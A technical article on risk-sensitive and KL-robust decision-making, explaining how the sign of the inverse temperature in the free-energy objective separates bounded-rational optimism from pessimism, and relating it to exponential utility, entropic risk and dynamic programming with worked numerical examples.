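# Negative inverse temperature, risk sensitivity and KL-robust decision-making

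## Utility, relative entropy and the free-energy objective

In decision theory, the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximize expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a number for how good it is, weights these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, and takes the option with the largest total. Following this rule exactly requires unlimited time to compare options and complete trust in the probabilities. Economists, control engineers and students of bounded rationality (decision-making with limited time, memory and computing power) have relaxed one or the other of these requirements by adding a second term to expected utility, which depends on how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their formulas are the same up to a change of signs and symbols. A single parameter, the inverse temperature β, sets the weight of the second term. The formula describes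 an agent that has too little time to think when β is positive, and one that distrusts its own model of the world when β is negative.

### Expected utility and the baseline

Write x for an outcome, U(x) for its utility and q(x) for the probability the agent gives it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use the economists' word "lottery" for a set of outcomes together with these two functions. Expected utility theory ranks lotteries by the average

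E_q[U] = Σ q(x) U(x).

Consider a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, against a sure payoff of 0.4, with all payoffs already expressed in units of utility. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5, so an expected-utility maximizer takes it. The same agent would take a gamble between −10 and 11 just as readily, because the average is again 0.5. As Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out, such an agent sees no difference between two actions whose utilities have the same mean, however much their variances differ. (A dislike of monetary risk can still enter through the utility function itself, if a second thousand dollars adds less utility than the first.)

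The distribution q is the baseline model. In ordinary expected utility theory, q is what the agent believes, and the agent evaluates everything under it. In the theories that follow, the agent starts with q and ends up with another distribution p, with a penalty for the difference between them. If x is one of the agent's actions, q gives the probabilities with which it would act before deliberating, and p gives the probabilities after it has deliberated. If x is something that happens to the agent, q is its model of the world and p is a distorted version of that model. Ortega and Braun use the same mathematics for both cases.

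### Relative entropy

The gap between p and q needs a measure, and the one that all these theories share is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)].

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is how many times as likely an outcome x is under p as under q. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of that ratio, with outcomes weighted by p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit equals about 0.693 nats.

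Let q be the fair gamble, and let p give the payoff of 1 a probability of 0.9. Then KL(p‖q) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.368 nats. This means that each draw from p gives, on average, 0.368 nats of evidence that it came from p rather than q.

Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Swapping them in the example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. If p instead makes the payoff of 1 certain, KL(p‖q) is log 2, or 0.693 nats, but KL(q‖p) is infinite, because a payoff of 0 is possible under q and impossible under p. In general, KL(p‖q) is infinite whenever p gives some probability to an outcome to which q gives none.

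An agent penalized in proportion to KL(p‖q) therefore incurs only a finite penalty for ignoring an outcome that its baseline allows, but it can never consider one that its baseline excludes. If the designer of the baseline forgot some kind of accident, the agent will ignore it at every setting of β.

### The free-energy objective for positive β

The objective that Ortega and Braun propose is expected utility minus a price for relative entropy:

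F[p] = E_p[U] − (1/β) KL(p‖q), with β > 0.

The agent chooses the p that maximizes F. Ortega and Braun intend this for an agent that must act before it has weighed every option, such as an antelope choosing which way to flee as a predator approaches. Getting from the default q to a better-informed p takes computation, which they measure by the relative entropy. The factor 1/β converts this measure from nats into units of utility.

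Ortega and colleagues use a model of search to explain why a logarithm should measure the effort of thinking. An agent draws candidates at random from a set B until one falls in a smaller target set A. On average this takes 1/Pr(A|B) draws, where Pr(A|B) is the chance that a single draw hits the target. They require a measure of effort that depends only on this chance, is higher for less likely targets, and adds up over stages, so that narrowing the search from C to B and then from B to A takes as much effort as going straight from C to A. Because the chances multiply from stage to stage while the effort must add, the measure has to be a multiple of −log Pr(A|B). Under this measure, cutting the candidates from a million to half a million takes as much effort as cutting them from two to one. When the agent ends with a distribution over choices instead of a single choice, the same measure yields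 the relative entropy term in F.

The argument is sound within its scope, but it makes the strong simplification that a single number can represent limits of time, energy, memory and attention. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge this as their central assumption. Ortega and Braun also leave open how their measure of resource use relates to the running time and storage that computer scientists measure.

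The best p has a closed form:

p_β(x) = q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = E_q[exp(βU)].

The agent multiplies each baseline probability by exp(βU(x)) and then divides by Z so that the probabilities again sum to one. Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting, and physicists know the result as a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. The largest value that F can reach is

(1/β) log E_q[exp(βU)].

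To see why, take the logarithm of p/p_β, average it under p, and rearrange. For any p whatever, this gives

F[p] = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p_β).

Only the last term depends on p. When β is positive, this term is at most zero and reaches zero only when p equals p_β, so p_β is the maximizer and (1/β) log Z is the maximum.

At β = +2, the gamble's payoff of 0 keeps a weight of 1 and its payoff of 1 gets a weight of e², about 7.39. Tilting therefore raises the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.881, which is also the expected utility under the tilted distribution. The relative entropy is 0.328 nats. Multiplying it by 1/β = 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.164, and subtracting this from the expected utility gives a free-energy objective of 0.717.

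No other distribution does better. An agent that stayed with the baseline would incur no penalty and get 0.5. One that guaranteed the payoff of 1 would incur a penalty of 0.347 and get 0.653. The sure payoff of 0.4 keeps that value at every β, because its baseline allows only one outcome and any departure from it would incur an infinite penalty.

The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that the agent values as highly as the gamble, is 0.717. It lies above the mean of 0.5 because, with β positive, the agent values the gamble as if it had some influence over the outcome, even though nobody controls the coin toss. Ortega and colleagues describe a sampling procedure that shows how much influence. The agent draws an outcome from q and keeps it with probability exp(β[U(x) − 1]), where 1 is the best payoff available; otherwise it rejects the outcome and draws again. At β = 2 it always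 keeps a payoff of 1, but keeps a payoff of 0 only 13.5 percent of the time. It needs 1.76 draws on average, and 88.1 percent of the outcomes it keeps are payoffs of 1, the same proportion as in the tilted distribution.

A larger β makes the agent more selective. At β = 10 the gamble is worth 0.931, and as β grows without limit the value approaches 1, the best payoff. As β approaches zero, the agent accepts its first draw and the value returns to 0.5. When x is an event in the world rather than the agent's own action, Ortega and Braun describe the limit of infinite β as an extremely optimistic observer who believes only in the best possible outcome.

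One corollary in the 2012 paper leaves the baseline probabilities out of Z, though the summary formulas later in the paper include them. The omission is an error, since it would make the gamble worth 1.06, more than the most it can pay.

The same tilted distribution also maximizes expected utility when relative entropy is limited rather than penalized. If the limit is 0.328 nats, the highest expected utility the agent can get from the gamble is again 0.881. In that case β is a Lagrange multiplier, a number adjusted until the constraint holds. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) introduces β through the reverse problem, where the aim is to depart as little as possible from the baseline while keeping the average of some quantity at a given value.

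The name "free energy" comes from thermodynamics. A system's Helmholtz free energy is its energy minus temperature times entropy, and it measures how much of the energy can do useful work at a constant temperature. In the decision problem, utility corresponds to negative energy and 1/β to temperature, which is why β is called the inverse temperature. The match is loose, because strictly speaking F corresponds to a negative difference between two free energies, as Ortega and colleagues note. Gottwald and Braun also warn against confusing F with variational free energy, which comes from machine learning and is used by neuroscientists in the theory of Active Inference. Variational free energy measures how far an agent's beliefs and policies deviate from reference models, and it has a different motivation.

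### Costs, signs and symbols

Engineers tend to minimize costs where economists maximize utilities. A cost is a negative utility, so U = −C. Gottwald and Braun, for instance, use energies where Ortega and Braun use utilities, and minimize expected energy plus (1/β) KL(p‖q). This objective is −F, and β keeps its sign.

Cautious agents have a negative β, so when working with costs it is convenient to write κ = −β and call κ the risk-aversion parameter. The factor exp(βU) then becomes exp(κC), and a larger κ means more caution. The penalty weight is λ = 1/κ.

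Some sources use θ instead of β, but they differ on its sign. *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (Whittle, 1981), an early paper on controllers that account for a cost's variability as well as its size, minimizes costs with a parameter θ. Whittle writes in the abstract, "The scalar –θ is a measure of risk-aversion," so a cautious controller has a negative θ, just as it has a negative β. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* instead use exp(θz) for a cost z, with a positive θ for caution. Copying a value of θ from the notes into Whittle's equations without changing its sign would therefore turn a cautious controller into a risk-seeking one.

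*Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents* (Vitale, 2013) reports that Whittle's later (1990) formulation minimizes log E[exp(ρC/2)], with ρ positive for a risk-averse agent. If ρ is the −θ of the 1981 paper, as the two descriptions suggest, then κ = −θ/2.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who study decision-makers that doubt their own models, also use the symbol θ, but for the penalty weight λ. *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture in QuantEcon's open online series on computational economics, gives the value of a gamble as −θ log E_q[exp(−U/θ)], which is the free-energy value with β = −1/θ. Here θ is positive, and caution increases as θ falls. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, which draws on Hansen and Sargent's work, adds a risk-sensitivity parameter σ with θ = −1/σ, so σ equals β. In QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*,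 however, σ has a factor of one half, so β equals σ/2.

| Tradition | Aim | Parameter | Cautious case | Relation to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-energy work | maximize utility | β | β < 0 | (same) |
| Whittle | minimize cost | θ | θ < 0 | β = θ/2 |
| Hansen and Sargent, robustness | maximize utility | θ | θ > 0, more cautious as θ falls | β = −1/θ |
| Hansen and Sargent, risk sensitivity | maximize utility | σ | σ < 0 | β = σ, or σ/2 where the formula has a half |

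Notation differs even among the free-energy papers. Ortega and colleagues (2015) write α for the inverse temperature, whereas Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, used α for the temperature, 1/β. The two quantities have the same sign, but when utilities run from 0 to 1, an α of 10 means almost unlimited search in the 2015 paper and hardly any in the 2011 paper.

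The formula (1/β) log E_q[exp(βU)] still gives a value for the gamble when β is negative. But the account of deliberation no longer fits, because a negative 1/β would mean that the agent gains utility simply by thinking harder. The formula therefore needs a different interpretation for negative β.

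## What changes when the inverse temperature is negative

Take the same objective, F[p] = E_p[U] − (1/β) KL(p‖q), and set β to −2. The factor −1/β is now +0.5, so relative entropy adds to F instead of subtracting from it. With the penalty weight λ = −1/β, the objective becomes

F[p] = E_p[U] + λ KL(p‖q), with λ > 0.

When β is negative, the relevant extremum of F is its minimum. In the gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, an agent that maximized F could make the payoff of 1 certain and get a value of 1 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 1.347, which is more than the gamble can pay.

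### From a maximum to a minimum

Expected utility is linear in p, so a half-and-half mixture of two distributions has an expected utility halfway between theirs. Relative entropy is convex in p, so the mixture's relative entropy is lower than the average of the two. When β is positive, F is a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave and has a single peak. A negative β adds the convex function instead, which makes F convex with a single lowest point. For the gamble, if p is the probability of the payoff of 1, the second derivative of F is −1/[βp(1 − p)], and its sign depends only on the sign of β.

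The formulas for the best distribution and its value keep their form, because the identity behind them holds for every β except zero:

F[p] = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p_β).

When β is negative, the last term is at least zero, and is zero only when p equals p_β. The tilted distribution p_β, which maximizes the objective for positive β, therefore minimizes it for negative β, and the minimum is (1/β) log Z.

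At β = −2, the payoff of 0 keeps a weight of 1 and the payoff of 1 gets a weight of e⁻², about 0.135. Tilting lowers the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.119. The relative entropy is again 0.328 nats, so the penalty is 0.164, and adding it to the expected utility of 0.119 gives a value of 0.283. Every other distribution gives a higher value. For example, the baseline gives 0.5, and certainty of the 0 payoff gives 0.347. Because 0.283 is less than the sure payoff of 0.4, the agent now prefers the sure payoff. It switches from the gamble when β falls below about −0.82.

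Ortega and colleagues state explicitly that the maximizer becomes a minimizer when β is negative. The summary in Ortega and Braun writes "max" for every real β. This is correct only for positive β, but the closed formulas that follow hold for both signs.

Taking the minimum also removes the difficulty that an agent with a negative β would seem to benefit from thinking harder. The distribution p is now chosen by an imagined opponent, usually called nature, to minimize F. Nature lowers F by reducing the agent's expected utility, but each nat of distortion adds a penalty of λ. In the gamble, the distortion reduces expected utility by 0.381 and adds a penalty of 0.164, so the value falls 0.217 below 0.5.

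Ortega and colleagues adapt the sampling procedure from the positive case by replacing the best payoff in the acceptance rule with the worst. Nature draws an outcome from q, always accepts a payoff of 0, and accepts a payoff of 1 only 13.5 percent of the time. It needs 1.76 draws on average to accept an outcome, the same as the optimist at β = +2.

### The three limits

The value of the gamble rises steadily with β, from the worst payoff to the best:

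| β | Tilted chance of winning | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | 0 (minimum of U) |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.069 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.283 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.5 | 0.5 (mean of U) |
| +2 | 0.881 | 0.717 |
| +10 | 0.99995 | 0.931 |
| +∞ | 1 | 1 (maximum of U) |

Near β = 0, log E_q[exp(βU)] is approximately βE_q[U], and dividing by β leaves the mean. When β is large and negative, the worst outcome dominates Z. If that outcome has utility U_min and baseline probability q_min, the value is approximately

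U_min + (1/|β|) log(1/q_min).

The second term shrinks to zero, but slowly if the worst outcome is rare. Suppose the payoff of 0 has a baseline probability of one in a million. The gamble is worth 0.999997 at β = −2, 0.998 at β = −10, and 0.46 at β = −30. At any finite β, the agent still takes into account how unlikely the worst outcome is. In the limit, it uses the baseline probabilities only to determine which outcomes are possible.

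Tilting never changes the relative odds of two outcomes with the same utility. The limiting distribution is therefore uniform over the worst outcomes, as Ortega and colleagues describe it, only if the baseline gives those outcomes equal probabilities.

### Anti-rational actors and pessimistic observers

Ortega and Braun interpret a negative β differently for an agent's actions and its observations. In the limit as β goes to negative infinity, an agent choosing an action always picks the worst one, and they call this actor "anti-rational". In the same limit, an observer is extremely pessimistic and anticipates only the worst outcome.

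Both readings produce the same numbers. Suppose that two buttons have payoffs of 0 and 1, and that the agent presses each half the time by default. At β = −2 it defeats its own purposes by pressing the button with payoff 0 with probability 0.881. If a coin decides between the payoffs instead, the same formula describes a cautious agent, which expects to get 0 with probability 0.881, values the gamble at 0.283 and keeps its sure 0.4. The pessimistic reading therefore depends on a fact outside the formula, namely that the environment determines the payoff.

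The earlier paper *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) builds this fact into its axioms. They require a decision-maker to give higher probability to events with higher utility, and an adversarial opponent to do the opposite. The first requirement forces the factor that converts information into utility to be positive, and the second forces it to be negative. In the 2015 paper, by contrast, the argument from search effort yields only positive values, and Ortega and colleagues then extend the parameter to all real numbers. The search argument therefore doesn't support negative values, which have to be justified by the idea of an opponent or by a reason to be cautious.

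### One inverse temperature per node

In most decisions, the agent acts and then the world responds. Using a single negative β for both steps would make the agent pessimistic about the world and also make it favour its own worse options. Suppose the agent chooses between the gamble and the sure 0.4, with equal default probabilities and β = −2. It values the gamble at 0.283, less than the sure 0.4, and therefore takes the gamble with probability 0.558. As β falls without limit, the value it assigns to the gamble approaches the worst payoff, zero, so the probability that it takes the gamble approaches 1.

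Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, avoid this by giving each node of a decision tree its own inverse temperature. Game-playing programs already use trees with three kinds of node. At a node where the program moves, it takes the maximum of the values that follow; at an opponent's node it takes the minimum; and where dice decide, as in backgammon, it takes the average. One formula covers all three:

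F(node) = (1/β) log E_q[exp(β(R + F(next node)))].

Here R is the immediate reward for a move, q gives the default probabilities of the moves, and β is the node's inverse temperature. The calculation starts at the ends of the tree and works backwards. It gives the maximum when β is infinitely positive, the average when β is zero, and the minimum when β is infinitely negative.

In the example, suppose the coin's node keeps β = −2 and the agent's node has β = +10. The gamble is still worth 0.283, but the agent now takes the sure payoff with probability 0.763, and the whole decision is worth 0.358. If the agent's β is +∞, it always takes the sure payoff, and the decision is worth 0.4. Caution requires this arrangement, in which the agent maximizes over its own actions, taking into account that nature will minimize over distributions.

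When the agent's own β is infinitely positive, nature's β determines which of several standard decision rules the agent follows. Ortega and Braun call the β at nature's nodes the "rationality of the environment". If it is zero, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If it is positive, the agent is risk-seeking. If it is negative but finite, the agent is risk-averse, as if it faced an opponent with limited means. If it is infinitely negative, the agent follows the minimax rule and picks the action whose worst outcome is best, as if the opponent always made the most harmful move.

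The sign of a node's β depends on whether the move serves the agent's interests, not strictly on who makes it. Ortega and colleagues point out that a maximizing node can equally well represent a cooperative partner. Nature's nodes can also have different values of β. In Ortega and colleagues' tree for an urn with an unknown mix of colours, the negative β applies to the choice of the mix, so the agent distrusts a parameter of its model.

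### The sign depends on the utilities

On this reading, a positive β represents help from the environment and a negative β represents harm. In the 2015 paper, Ortega and colleagues call two decision problems equivalent when they have the same baseline, tilted distribution and certainty equivalent. They show that every problem has an equivalent at every other nonzero inverse temperature, so an outsider who knows only these three things cannot infer the sign of β.

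To see this, start with a utility U at inverse temperature α, and let F be its certainty equivalent. The tilted distribution satisfies log(p/q) = α(U − F). A second utility V at inverse temperature β gives the same p and the same F if β(V − F) = α(U − F). Solving for V gives

V = (α/β)U + (1 − α/β)F.

For α = −2 and β = +2, this reduces to V = 2F − U, which reflects the utilities about the certainty equivalent F. In the gamble, F is 0.283, so the outcome that paid 0 now has a utility of 0.566 and the outcome that paid 1 has a utility of −0.434. The second agent is an optimist with reversed preferences. Both agents value the gamble at 0.283 and expect the outcome that paid 0 with probability 0.881, but for different reasons. The pessimist dislikes that outcome and expects the environment to work against it, while the optimist likes the outcome and expects the environment to help.

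The sign of β therefore has meaning only when something else determines the utilities. For the agent's own actions, its choices alone cannot determine them. An agent that presses the first button 88.1 percent of the time could be anti-rational with utilities U or bounded-rational with utilities V. The usual convention is to treat the agent's own β as positive and infer its utilities from its choices.

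After that step, the sign of β at nature's nodes has observable consequences. A sure outcome is worth its own utility at every β, so an agent that picks a sure 1 over a sure 0 cannot have the utilities V. If its utilities are 0 and 1, a value of 0.283 for the gamble implies that β is −2. Changing the odds also distinguishes the two agents, because the equivalence holds for only one baseline at a time. If the chance of the second outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the pessimist's value for the gamble rises to 0.753, while the optimist's value, with utilities V, falls to −0.187.

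The equivalence extends to whole trees, with a consequence that Ortega and colleagues find counterintuitive. A bounded-rational version of a minimax problem is equivalent to one in which the agent is anti-rational and risk-seeking, and picks a harmful action in the hope that the environment will save it. For the choice between the gamble and the sure payoff, the equivalent problem changes the agent's β from +10 to −10 and nature's from −2 to +2, and transforms the utilities at each node. At the agent's node, the gamble then has a utility of 0.432 and the sure payoff 0.315. The anti-rational agent still takes the sure payoff with probability 0.763, but now because it is the worse option, and the decision is still worth 0.358. The exact minimax rule has no such equivalent because the transformation requires finite inverse temperatures.

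Ortega and Lee (2014) show in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that an agent maximizing free energy at positive β also implicitly plays against an imaginary adversary, but this one distorts the agent's rewards instead of its probabilities.

### Negative temperature in physics

Physicists also use negative inverse temperatures, and the mathematics is closely related. They define β, up to a constant, as the rate at which a system's entropy (the logarithm of the number of available microscopic states) rises with its energy. *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature* (Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues, 2021) explains that β is negative when additional energy leaves fewer states available. This can't happen with ordinary moving particles, because their kinetic energy has no upper limit and more energy always makes more states available.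 But β can be negative for magnetic spins. For example, ten spins that each have an energy of 0 or 1 can share a total energy of 5 in 252 ways, a total of 9 in 10 ways, and a total of 10 in only one way.

A state of energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−βE), so a negative β makes high-energy states more probable than low-energy ones. With energy as negative utility, the gamble at β = −2 corresponds to a single spin that is in its higher-energy state 88.1 percent of the time. The change from positive to negative β is smooth in both settings, even though the temperature 1/β jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity as β passes through zero.

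Physicists disagree about whether absolute temperature can be negative. Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, argue for a different definition of entropy, under which it never is. Schneider, Mandt and colleagues (2014), in *Comment on "Consistent thermostatistics forbids negative absolute temperatures"*, reply to them that negative temperatures are both consistent and necessary for systems with an upper limit on energy. The dispute is mainly about isolated systems. Both sides accept the exponential formula, which is the part that decision theory borrows.

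Schneider and colleagues also use a physical counterpart of the equivalence between U and V, in which the same thermal state belongs to one energy function at temperature T and to its negative at −T. But a physicist can tell which description is right by measuring energy, for example by putting the system in contact with another one. Energy flows from the system with the smaller β to the one with the larger β, whatever their signs, until both reach the same intermediate value. Nodes in a decision tree don't equalize in this way, so a node at β = +10 can stay next to one at β = −2 indefinitely.

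In physics, negative temperature normally requires an upper limit on energy to keep the formula finite. The equivalent in a decision problem would be a limit on how bad an outcome can be. A pessimistic agent does not always need such a limit, because the baseline q also weights the outcomes. If q makes large losses rare enough, the agent's value for a gamble with unlimited losses can still be finite.

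## The certainty equivalent of exponential utility

An agent can show the same caution without a distorted model or an opponent. It assigns the same values to gambles if it fully trusts its baseline q and maximizes expected utility, with utility an exponential function of the payoff.

### The same value from expected utility

So far U has stood for utility. Here it becomes a payoff, written x, such as money or a score, and a second function u gives the agent's utility for each payoff:

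u(x) = −exp(−κx), with κ > 0.

This utility rises with x, but each additional unit of payoff adds less than the one before. Its values are negative, which doesn't matter because adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes no choices. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalent form (1 − exp(−κx))/κ, which approaches x as κ approaches zero.

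A sure payoff c is as good as the gamble when exp(−κc) = E_q[exp(−κx)]. Taking logarithms gives the certainty equivalent:

c = −(1/κ) log E_q[exp(−κx)].

With β = −κ, this is the free-energy value (1/β) log E_q[exp(βU)]. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) derives it in the same way but writes β for κ, so a positive β means caution there.

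At κ = 2, the even gamble between 0 and 1 has an expected utility of −(1 + 0.135)/2 = −0.568, while the sure 0.4 has a utility of −exp(−0.8) = −0.449, so the agent takes the sure payoff. At κ = 0.5, the gamble has an expected utility of −0.803 and the sure payoff has a utility of −0.819, so the agent gambles. It is indifferent when exp(−0.4κ) = (1 + exp(−κ))/2, which gives the same switching point as before, κ ≈ 0.82. This agent believes at every κ that it would win half the time, so its caution comes entirely from the curvature of u.

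### Constant absolute risk aversion

The gap between a gamble's mean and its certainty equivalent is the risk premium, which is 0.217 for the gamble at κ = 2. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, relates this premium to a local measure of risk aversion. To derive the measure, add a small risk with mean zero and variance σ² to a payoff x. The risk lowers expected utility by about −u″(x)σ²/2, and a sure loss of π lowers it by about u′(x)π. Setting the two equal gives

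π ≈ (σ²/2) × [−u″(x)/u′(x)].

The ratio in brackets is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, also called the Arrow–Pratt measure after Pratt and the economist Kenneth Arrow. For exponential utility it equals κ at every x. If the ratio is κ everywhere, then the logarithm of u′ is linear in x with slope −κ, so u is exponential up to a scale factor and an added constant. Economists therefore say that exponential utility has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA.

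### Mean, variance and higher cumulants

The certainty equivalent can be expanded in powers of κ. The logarithm of E[exp(tx)] is a power series in t whose coefficients define the cumulants of the distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and is positive when the long tail is on the side of high payoffs. Putting t = −κ and dividing by −κ gives

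c = mean − κ·variance/2 + κ²·(third cumulant)/6 − κ³·(fourth cumulant)/24 + …

The gamble has a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.25, a third cumulant of zero and a fourth of −0.125. At κ = 2, the mean and variance alone give a certainty equivalent of 0.25. Adding the fourth cumulant's term raises this to 0.292, close to the exact 0.283. The mean-variance approximation puts the switch to the sure payoff at κ = 0.8, instead of the exact 0.82. It fails for large κ. At κ = 10 it gives −0.75 for a gamble that can't pay less than 0. The full cumulant series diverges once κ exceeds π.

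The third cumulant distinguishes gambles that have the same mean and variance. Suppose one gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another loses 8 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays 2. Both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. At κ = 0.1, the first is worth 0.653 and the second 0.414, because the exponential gives extra weight to the rare large loss.

For a Gaussian payoff every cumulant after the second is zero, so the value is exactly the mean minus κ·variance/2. (*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* by Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023, omits the factor of one half from this formula.) Udovichenko and colleagues use the Gaussian case to test learning algorithms on a trading problem with a known solution. Suppose a share's price rises by $1 a day on average with a standard deviation of $10, and κ is 0.001 per dollar. Holding *a* shares for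 a day is worth *a* − 0.05*a*², which is largest at *a* = 10, where it equals $5, so the agent holds ten shares regardless of its wealth.

### Shifting, adding and doubling payoffs

Adding a constant k to every payoff multiplies E[exp(−κx)] by exp(−κk), so the certainty equivalent rises by exactly k. At κ = 2, an even gamble between 10 and 11 is worth 10.283. An agent's existing wealth is such a constant, so it never affects the agent's choices.

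The combined value of two independent gambles is the sum of their separate values, because the expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations. Two independent copies of the gamble are therefore worth 0.566 at κ = 2. The values need not add if the gambles are dependent. For example, if the second gamble pays 1 exactly when the first pays 0, the pair always pays 1 and is worth 1.

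If a single coin toss decides both payoffs, the pair pays 0 or 2, which is the original gamble at double the stakes. It is worth 0.337, much less than 0.566. Multiplying the payoffs by m has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying κ by m. So κ has units, and an agent that switches from dollars to cents must divide its κ by 100 to keep making the same choices.

### The entropic risk measure

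Financial mathematicians call −c the entropic risk measure:

ρ(X) = (1/κ) log E[exp(−κX)].

It is the sure amount that someone would have to add to a position X to make it as good as nothing. (Some authors use the name for c itself.)

A risk measure is convex if the risk of a mixture of two positions is never more than the average of their separate risks with the same weights, so diversifying never makes things worse. The entropic measure is convex because, for a weight a between 0 and 1, E[exp(−κ(aX + (1 − a)Y))] is at most E[exp(−κX)]^a · E[exp(−κY)]^(1−a) by Hölder's inequality, and taking logarithms gives the result.

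A coherent risk measure must also be positively homogeneous, so that doubling a position doubles its risk. Entropic risk does not meet this requirement. At κ = 2, the gamble at double stakes has an entropic risk of −0.337, whereas twice the original risk is −0.566. Combining two identical positions has made them riskier than the sum of the parts, which a coherent measure never allows. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) mistakenly call the entropic measure coherent in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, although they observe in the same paper that it is not positively homogeneous. Bahrami and colleagues correctly classify it as not coherent.

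*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) describes the failure as a problem in finance, where amounts come in different currencies. Converting κ along with the payoffs solves the currency problem, but a real change in the size of the stakes still changes the agent's attitude to risk. A related measure, the entropic value at risk, restores coherence by choosing κ separately for each gamble. For a chosen probability α, it is the largest value over κ of c − (1/κ) log(1/α). When the payoffs double, the maximizing κ halves and the result doubles.

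### Why dynamic programming needs the exponential form

Dynamic programming solves a multi-step problem by working backwards from the last step. This is simplest when the best choice at each step does not depend on what the agent has already collected.

Suppose the agent tosses the coin for 0 or 1, then chooses between a second toss and a sure 0.4. An agent with exponential utility at κ = 2 takes the 0.4 whatever the first result. Now let the agent's utility be the square root of its total payoff. If the first toss paid 0, the sure 0.4 has a utility of 0.632 and the second toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so this agent also takes the 0.4. But if the first toss paid 1, the values are 1.183 for the sure 0.4 and 1.207 for the second toss, so it tosses again. A planner working backwards for this agent has to solve the last step separately for every total the agent might have reached.

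Only linear and exponential utilities rank gambles the same way when any constant k is added to every payoff. If a utility u has this property, then u(x + k) must equal u(x) up to scale and an added constant. Differentiating with respect to x shows that the ratio −u″/u′ is the same at x + k as at x. Since this holds for every k, the ratio is constant, and u is linear or exponential.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade prove a more general result for Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. They show that the mean and the exponential certainty equivalent are the only statistics of the total reward that dynamic programming can optimize exactly, even for algorithms that track the whole distribution of future rewards. The result applies to a fixed, finite number of steps without discounting; a discount factor shrinks later rewards,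 which has the same effect as lowering κ over time. For a fixed policy, dynamic programming can also compute the variance and higher moments. To optimize other objectives, such as the probability of ending below some threshold, the planner usually has to add the running total to the state, which can make the computation far larger.

Additivity alone allows more rules. Mu and colleagues study rules that give each bounded gamble a value, never prefer a worse distribution of payoffs, and add up over independent gambles. They prove that every such rule is a weighted average of exponential certainty equivalents at different values of κ, including negative and infinite ones. For example, an equal average of the certainty equivalents at κ = 0 and κ = 2 values the running gamble at 0.392. Adding the axioms of expected utility reduces the average to a single κ.

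Mu and colleagues apply their theorem to a bank where a trader chooses futures contracts and an administrator chooses insurance for the building. If the two choose separately, they can end up with a combination that is less likely to exceed any given amount than the one they rejected. Under mild conditions, they are certain to avoid this only if both use the same additive rule.

These results hold only if the distribution of losses has thin tails. Suppose that a loss exceeds any size s with probability exp(−s), so that its mean is 1. The certainty equivalent is then (1/κ) log(1 − κ), which is −1.39 at κ = 0.5 and −2.56 at κ = 0.9. It is minus infinity once κ reaches 1. If the probability of exceeding s instead falls like 1/s³, the certainty equivalent is minus infinity at every positive κ.

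In *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, Whitmeyer (2026) identifies the risk-averse additive rules that give a finite value to every gamble with a finite pth moment, meaning that the average of |x|^p is finite. If p is below 2, the only such rule is the mean. If p is 2 or more, the value must be the mean minus a non-negative multiple of the variance. But such a rule can value a gamble below its worst payoff, as the value of −0.75 for the running gamble showed. According to earlier work that Mu and colleagues cite, only the mean remains if the rule must also never rank a worse distribution above a better one.

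### Small stakes, large stakes and wealth

The main objection to exponential utility is that no single κ gives sensible choices at both small and large stakes. Suppose the running gamble pays a million instead of 1. At κ = 2 it is worth only 0.347, so the agent still prefers the sure 0.4. Because exp(−κx) can't fall below zero, an even chance of any prize or nothing is worth at most (log 2)/κ, however large the prize.

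Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, gives Hansson's example of a person with constant absolute risk aversion who is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $0 or $21. If y = exp(−7κ), indifference means that y = (1 + y³)/2, which gives y = 0.618 and κ ≈ 0.069 per dollar. This person values an even chance of a million dollars at about $10, and prefers a sure $7 to any chance below 38 percent (Rabin gives 40) of winning a prize, however large.

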